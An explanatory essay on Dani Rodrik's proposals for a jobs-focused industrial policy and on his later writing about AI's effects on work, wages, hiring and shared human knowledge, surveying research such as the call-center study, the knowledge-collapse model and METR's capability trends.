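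In Rodrik's plan, Congress passes a law with general principles and some money, and local groups bid for the money. A mayor could lead a bid, or a coalition of businesses and civic organizations, with workers taking part. The winners set a goal for good jobs by a certain date, appoint a full-time official, and offer firms services such as customized training, infrastructure and help with technology in return for commitments. Rodrik called this exchange "the essential kernel of a good industrial policy" at a panel covered in Route Fifty's *The Case for Expanding Industrial Policy to Cover Service Jobs* (2022). By 2023, he was suggesting "regional business bureaus", according to Conversable Economist's *What would a job based industrial policy look like* (2023).

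Suppose a home-care agency promises to create 60 full-time jobs at an agreed wage within two years, and the county pays for training. After a year the agency has created 35. A county official looks for the reason instead of fining the agency. If aides are quitting because they have no child care, the county might help with that, or the two sides might lower the target. The agency loses its support only if it fails to report, reports falsely, or keeps missing a target that similar agencies meet.

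American states and cities spend more than $46 billion a year on business tax incentives but $1 billion on customized training and business advice, according to figures from the economist Tim Bartik that Rodrik cites. The average subsidy that officials negotiate with a single firm is $160 million for 1,500 promised jobs, or about $107,000 per job. Bartik finds that services such as training and advice can create jobs at a much lower cost.

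Rodrik intends the scheme to be voluntary only at first. His later work with Charles Sabel, a professor at Columbia Law School, moves gradually toward the kind of regulation he had suggested in The Jordan Times. If the voluntary programs succeed, governments would start requiring other firms to submit credible plans for better jobs, and could penalize those that persistently fall short despite being offered help. By then officials would know what similar firms had achieved, so they wouldn't have to predict a technology's effects without evidence.

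### The evidence on training and regional aid

Rodrik and Stantcheva favor "sectoral" training programs, which prepare people for particular industries. The evidence for these programs is unusually good, and they do much better than general training programs, which have a mixed record. Project Quest in San Antonio, for example, combines a job credential with soft skills and works with community colleges and employers. Such programs also help with practical obstacles like transport and child care.

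Researchers have tested several of these programs by randomly assigning applicants to the program or a comparison group. Lawrence Katz and three co-authors reviewed these trials in 2020 and found that participants earned 14% to 39% more in the year after training, largely because they got into better-paid jobs. However, the programs screen their applicants, so people less ready to work might gain less. Researchers also can't easily tell from a trial whether a graduate took a job that someone else would otherwise have gotten. If good jobs are as scarce as Rodrik says, this probably happens fairly often.

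For regional policy, Rodrik and Stantcheva cite a study of Britain's Regional Selective Assistance, which paid up to 35% of investment costs in struggling areas. Chiara Criscuolo and three co-authors (2019) estimated the program's effect using changes in EU rules about which areas qualified and for how much. These changes were not a response to how well local firms were doing, so the comparison is fairly clean. Raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points increased manufacturing employment by about 10%. All the effect came from small firms, while large firms took the subsidies without expanding.

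The subsidies didn't raise productivity, though, which is awkward because Rodrik and Stantcheva insist that good jobs depend on higher productivity. They point out, fairly, that the program subsidized capital and never targeted good jobs. But this means the study supports regional aid as a way to create jobs and provides little evidence about their quality.

### Capture and weak agencies

Firms can exploit negotiated targets. The home-care agency knows far more than the county about why it missed its target, and it benefits if the county blames child care. Rodrik's main safeguard is comparing each firm with similar ones, which works in a city with 20 home-care agencies but not in a town with one large employer. He also relies on workers and community groups to watch the bargaining.

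Fixed rules don't prevent abuse either. Enterprise zones give tax breaks to every firm in an area without negotiation, and they have a generally poor record on jobs and investment. David Neumark and Helen Simpson reviewed the research and found that subsidies with screening and monitoring seem to do better. This is some of the best evidence for Rodrik's approach, although most of those programs had firmer conditions than he proposes.

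Rodrik is less worried by the common objection that governments can't pick winners. Solyndra, a solar company, went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving $535 million in loan guarantees from the Department of Energy, but Tesla got $465 million in loan support from the same department and repaid it early. Rodrik argues that we should judge the whole portfolio, as venture capitalists do. The comparison is imperfect because a venture fund owns part of its winners, so one large success can cover many losses, while a lender gets back only the loan and interest. The government's portfolio comes out ahead only if we count benefits to the public, which are much harder to add up.

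Rodrik says the real test is whether officials can let losers fail. Officials failed that test with Solyndra, which was hard to cut off because President Obama had praised it in public and its main private investor was one of his fundraisers. Yet Rodrik also wants local officials to have high-level political support, because without it they lack the power to coordinate other agencies. One practitioner told a Harvard meeting, "We are at the center of everything, but control nothing." That support could also make it harder for local officials to drop a company the mayor favors.

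Rodrik answers concerns about weak agencies by saying that governments build capacity through practice. That seems right, but it is a reason to start small. A rural county can't recruit leading scientists for a few years at a time, as DARPA can. The successful American training programs are also small and run by civic organizations, so nobody knows how well public agencies would do at a much larger scale.

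### From factories to care work

Rodrik would aim most industrial policy at services rather than manufacturing, its traditional focus. Manufacturing employed more than a third of American workers during the Second World War and employs less than 9% now, even though its share of output, adjusted for prices, has hardly changed. In South Korea, which did everything that advocates of manufacturing recommend, manufacturing's share of output rose from 20% to 29% in recent decades, while its share of employment fell from 26% to 17%.

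Rodrik's main example of a service is long-term care, where demand is growing but low pay causes a shortage of workers. He relies on Paul Osterman, an economist at MIT, who describes three ways to improve these jobs. The government can impose standards such as higher minimum wages, pay providers more through Medicare and Medicaid (the public insurance programs for older and poorer Americans), or make aides more productive. Rodrik thinks the third is the most reliable. Aides would get more training and discretion, along with digital tools for tracking a patient's condition. He expects this to reduce turnover and trips to the hospital.

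Technology is only part of what holds aides back. Many cannot change a bandage or give eye drops, largely because state rules reserve such tasks for nurses. The way care is funded is another obstacle, because when a better-trained aide keeps a patient out of the hospital, the savings go to the insurer rather than to the agency that pays the aide. Higher productivity would raise wages only if Medicare and Medicaid passed on some of the savings, so Osterman's second option looks like a condition for the third.

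Rodrik says rising productivity is one reason factory jobs disappeared, and the same could happen in services. Long-term care is among the safer choices, because the population is aging and much of the improvement would be better care rather than fewer hours of work. Retail, which he also mentions, looks riskier, since a shop that serves customers faster may need fewer cashiers.

### Trade and developing countries

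A country that demands better jobs may lose business to countries that don't. Rodrik and Stantcheva argue first that their strategy makes firms more productive and so better able to compete. They would also let governments restrict imports that undermine domestic labor standards, after a public inquiry with input from importers, exporters and consumer groups. Violations of workers' rights abroad could justify restrictions, but low wages alone would not. Importers and exporters would have good reason to oppose ordinary protectionism during the inquiry but little reason to defend forced labor in public.

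Poorer countries have a different problem because they import most of their technology from rich ones, and it may not be "appropriate", the term economists use for technology that suits a country's workers and capital. Cheap labor has traditionally let poor countries grow by moving farm workers into factories and exporting the goods they make. Suppose a shirt costs $10 to make in a rich country, including $4 in wages. A poor country with the same machines and a tenth of the wages saves $3.60 a shirt. If new machines cut the rich country's wage bill to $1 a shirt, the saving shrinks to 90 cents, which may not cover the cost of shipping and power cuts.

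In a 2021 paper on Tanzania and Ethiopia, Rodrik and three co-authors reported that the larger factories were productive but added few jobs, while small firms added jobs without becoming more productive. The large factories used far more machinery per worker than one would expect in countries with such low wages. Rodrik wrote in February 2022 that redirecting innovation toward labor would help both developing and advanced economies.

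That may be too optimistic, because ARPA-W would design tools for American nurses' aides and technicians, and nothing ensures that they would suit a garment worker in Addis Ababa. Some of the strategy even works against her. Rodrik and Stantcheva suggest that firms receiving help might have to delay moving production abroad, and they expect higher productivity at home to discourage such moves altogether.

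Rodrik now looks to services for good jobs in developing countries too, and in May 2026 he published a column called *How I Became a Manufacturing Skeptic*. Services can employ many people with little schooling, but shops and hairdressers can't export the way garment factories can. Their sales depend on local incomes, so they are likely to grow more slowly than South Korea's factories once did.

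## Rodrik on what AI does to work and to thinking

Rodrik described how AI had changed his own research in *To work for us, AI must not think for us*, a column of April 13, 2026, a month before the one on manufacturing. He says he has used AI to find datasets online, run statistical tests on them and produce tables and charts, with comments on what the results mean and how they relate to the academic literature. AI does this in less than half an hour, while a research assistant would need several days.

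Rodrik thinks AI could help less-skilled workers most, because it gives them abilities that other people already have. A junior customer-service agent can draw on the experience of senior colleagues, a craftsman can take on more technical work, and a small business can get cheap marketing advice. But he also worries that people will let AI do their thinking, which he considers a greater danger than job losses.

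In his 2020 columns Rodrik grouped AI with the robots and software that replace workers. He now contrasts it with automation, whose main purpose, he says, is to replace people on assembly lines and in sales and clerical jobs. His own example of AI as a research assistant doesn't fit the contrast very well, because AI makes the professor more productive by doing a junior employee's tasks, which is automation in the ordinary sense. The same tool would greatly help a young researcher who has no assistant, so its effect depends largely on who gets to use it.

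### Do less-skilled workers gain most?

The best evidence for Rodrik's hopeful claim comes from *Generative AI at Work*, a 2025 paper by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. A large software company gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. The agents could use the suggestions or ignore them. Because the company introduced the assistant in stages, the economists could compare agents who had it with those still waiting for it.

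Across 5,172 agents, the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled and least experienced agents gained about 30%. The best agents got only slightly faster, and the quality of their work declined a little. With the assistant, an agent two months into the job did about as well as one with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

This is strong evidence about one company. But customer support suits the technology unusually well, because many customers have similar problems and the software could learn from the best agents' past chats. The study measured agents' output but not changes in their pay.

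Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson are less hopeful about pay, and consider the effect on workers of technology that spreads expertise ambiguous. Expertise earns a premium partly because it is scarce. If a newcomer can match a six-month veteran after two months, the company has less reason to pay for experience, much as navigation apps made taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets less valuable. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) reach a related theoretical conclusion in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*. Even if AI only assists workers, wage gaps can widen when workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks.

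There is some evidence that this is happening. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, followed 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025 and measured each one's exposure to AI by people's actual use of Anthropic's model Claude. After 2023, real wage growth in the most exposed occupations fell by 6.7% compared with the others. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and 24.3% for service workers, while top earners saw no significant change. This is close to the opposite of what Rodrik expects. The evidence deserves only modest weight, because low-paid Americans got unusually large raises just after the pandemic, and the end of those raises could look like an effect of AI. But the finding is compatible with the call-center result, since the least skilled workers could gain the most in output without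 those gains raising their pay.

### How shared knowledge could collapse

Rodrik takes his argument about thinking from a model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026). Like his case for good jobs, the argument is about an externality. A person who works out how to solve their own problem also adds to what other people know about solving theirs, but has little reason to take that benefit into account.

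In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor, for instance, has to understand how a disease works as well as what is wrong with this patient. The economists assume that the details of the case are worth nothing without the general knowledge. Their argument then has four steps:

1. A doctor who studies a patient's case also learns a little about the disease. Other doctors benefit from this, but she gets no reward for it.
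2. An AI agent starts telling her what is wrong with each patient. Her decisions improve, and she studies less because studying now adds little to the advice.
3. The profession adds less to its shared knowledge, while new diseases and treatments keep making the old knowledge obsolete.
4. With less shared knowledge to apply, studying a case is worth less, so doctors study even less.

The third step has a simple formula:

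1 / K′ = 1 / (K + L) + D

K is the precision of shared knowledge now, K′ is its precision in the next period, L is what everyone's learning adds, and D is how much the world changes in between. If D is 0.25 and both K and L are 2, then K′ is also 2 and knowledge holds steady. If AI then cuts L to 1 and it stays there, K gradually falls and levels off at about 1.56. Knowledge disappears only if the fourth step is strong enough to keep pushing L down.

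That depends on how sharply people cut their effort when learning pays less, which economists call the elasticity of effort. The critical value in the model is 4, where a 10% fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by about a third. If the elasticity is below 4, better AI still reduces shared knowledge, but any community that has some knowledge settles at a stable level above zero. If it is above 4, a community that starts with too little knowledge eventually loses all of it, and once the AI is accurate enough, so does every other community, however much it knew at the start.

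Even without a collapse, more accurate AI makes people better off only up to a point, which under mild assumptions is below the highest possible accuracy. Beyond that point, making the advice a little better helps people less than the resulting loss of shared knowledge hurts them.

### When knowledge survives

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort that the result depends on. A value above 4 seems high for most professions. Acemoglu and his co-authors say that required years of medical training make effort less elastic, so a collapse is probably less likely among doctors than among volunteers who answer questions online. Activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers help one another, has fallen as people have turned to AI, and Wikipedia shows a similar pattern on topics that ChatGPT covers well.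 But these declines show only that people contribute less, which the model predicts even without a collapse.

The basic model also assumes that AI produces no general knowledge of its own. If AI produces some, shared knowledge no longer falls to zero, and if AI could fully replace human learning, the result wouldn't hold at all. AI now proves new theorems in mathematics, which is a serious challenge to the model. An engineer can use a theorem without following its proof, so for many purposes AI's contribution would be enough, even if a proof nobody understands doesn't add much to human knowledge.

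The threat is also smaller if people share what they learn more widely, but the benefit grows slowly. In a very large community, each tenfold increase in sharing raises the accuracy at which collapse begins by about the same amount. The result would also not hold if people could study general principles entirely separately from their own cases. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people and disappears before the next one arrives. Real grandparents teach the young without being paid, so they take account of some of the benefit that the model leaves out.

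The call-center study offers evidence against the second step. When the assistant went down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it. They had evidently learned from its advice instead of just copying it. But they learned mostly what the company's best agents already knew, and the study can't show who will solve new problems if those agents stop trying.

Rodrik accepts that total collapse is "only a theoretical possibility for now" and that better outcomes are possible. He still ranks the loss of thinking above the loss of jobs, without trying to compare their size. He seems to base this ranking on how bad the worst case would be. The two dangers may be connected. Acemoglu and his co-authors cite a 2025 model by Enrique Ide in which firms automate entry-level tasks and growth suffers because novices no longer pick up know-how by working with experts.

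### Disclosure, norms and restraint

Rodrik proposes that researchers disclose in detail how they used AI, and he suggests that AI tools could write these disclosures automatically. Journals and universities would give much more weight to "products of the human mind" when deciding what to publish and whom to promote. Organizations such as the Partnership on AI could spread general principles. He also expects new government regulation but doesn't say what it should require.

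Disclosure works best for tasks like running a regression, which leave a record. Rodrik worries more about AI that suggests the research question, or tells him how his work relates to other people's. An economist could get an idea from AI and sincerely remember it as her own.

The MIT Stone Center draws a much harsher policy from the same model. The policy would start with a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, lasting until people had rebuilt their shared knowledge, and then permanently cap the AI's accuracy. Governments might find it easier to supervise a few AI companies than millions of users. But the cap would mean deliberately giving patients worse advice today for the sake of later generations, and a health minister would probably struggle to defend that. Rodrik's norms avoid this problem because they don't make the advice less accurate.

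By November he was less confident that people would keep the tasks that require judgment. In *The Five Stages of AI Grief*, Rodrik (2026) admits that he had long clung to the idea that AI would execute while humans imagined. He then asked a chatbot to advise the US president on a shortage of home care aides. It wrote a technical memo that proposed federal matching grants, changes to Medicaid pay and a caregiver visa, along with a political strategy for selling the plan. When he asked for less conventional ideas, it suggested drafting young people into a National Care Corps and turning empty offices and malls into "care districts." None of the proposals he lists would give aides more skill or discretion, the solution he prefers. He was still impressed, and then sad about a world that needs human thought less every day.

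Rodrik concludes that people will have to restrain their use of AI, and he compares AI to performance-enhancing drugs. The comparison suits academic careers, which are partly a contest, but it fits medicine less well, because a patient wants the right diagnosis and doesn't care whether the doctor used AI to reach it.

He also compares the user of AI to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so he could not follow the Sirens. Sinha (2026), in *Modern-day Ulysses on AI sea*, replies that other people tied those knots, whereas a junior lawyer with a brief due in the morning has to resist alone. Sinha proposes that regulators require professionals to do a certain number of cases, drafts or audits unaided, as pilots must log three takeoffs and landings every 90 days to carry passengers. This seems more practical than disclosure. It also directly addresses the fourth step of the model, since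 requiring a minimum of learning keeps effort from falling to zero.

Rodrik insists that AI is not "outside our control", meaning that companies, professions and governments decide how to use it. He does not appear to have said publicly whether AI might escape human control or whether companies should slow its development.

### The jobs nobody was hired for

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US covered in Axios (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

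Young workers seem to have done worst. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) cites a November 2025 paper by Stanford researchers, which found that after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. The paper found no such decline among older workers.

However, Edlich and Slok, who found slower wage growth in exposed occupations, detected no effect on employment. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said a decade ago that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by US regulators, but radiologists are in short supply. Besides reading a scan, they check it against the patient's history, decide how urgent the case is and sign the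 report.

None of this shows how many jobs AI has eliminated. Companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced much higher interest rates, and either could explain a hiring freeze. Any freeze affects young people first, because they are looking for their first jobs. The contrast between exposed and unexposed occupations is better evidence of AI's effect, but the exposed ones include programming, where the earlier hiring boom was especially large. The fall of 700,000 has the same possible causes as the figure of 1.5 million, though only the larger figure depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

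If AI is responsible, Rodrik's evidence on externalities barely covers this kind of harm, because it is mostly about lost jobs. A graduate who never gets an office job instead loses the first rung of a career ladder, which Rodrik also values.

### If AI can do the whole job

Steering is much harder to argue for if AI can do whole jobs for less than people cost. The nonprofit METR tests AI on tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes a skilled person. In March 2025, the best public models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. This length is doubling about every 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, roughly the size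 of the job for which Rodrik no longer needs a research assistant. If the trend continues, the figure will pass a full working month during 2027.

Success half the time would not be good enough for most employers, and the models do worse when a task has no clear right answer. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Tawil reports that in March 2026 expert judges rated OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at least as good as human professionals 83% of the time on a sample of typical work tasks. At that time, the best system met the human standard on only about 4% of multi-day freelance projects. Those results are more than two METR doublings old, so the gap between doing tasks and doing whole jobs has probably narrowed a good deal.

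Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, ask when governments should steer technology and when they should just redistribute income. In their model, steering is more valuable when the safety net is less efficient. As technology makes labor less valuable, the value of steering rises at first, then declines past a certain point, and the best policy shifts toward redistribution.

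A bookkeeper who costs $40 an hour shows roughly why. If AI can do an hour of her work for $36, a tool that makes her 15% more productive lowers her cost for that work to about $35, and she keeps her job. If the price of AI falls to $4, she would have to become ten times as productive to match it. Without a tool that made her that productive, the government would have to pay $36 of every $40 to keep her employed, and it could give her that money whether she worked or not.

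In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek recommends steering AI now, partly to allow time to prepare for a world in which labor is worth little. His suggestions include a universal income that would start small and grow along with income from sources other than work. He thinks society should phase out work if machines eventually do nearly everything for less than it costs a person to live.

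Rodrik would probably put the turning point later. He values work for more than its pay, so he could justify spending more to save the bookkeeper's job than her wage alone would suggest. Korinek also counts the benefits of work beyond income, and says they matter more as a society gets richer. But a bookkeeper who knows that a $4 program could do her work, and that the government pays her employer not to use it, may not feel needed.

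Past that point, Korinek and Stiglitz would steer technology toward human well-being more than toward workers' productivity. For Rodrik, the most promising jobs left would be those that people want a human to do, such as care, teaching and therapy. This makes long-term care look like a better choice than it did when he was mainly worried about factories. But if bookkeepers and paralegals start applying to be home care aides, they will push down the wages he wants to raise.
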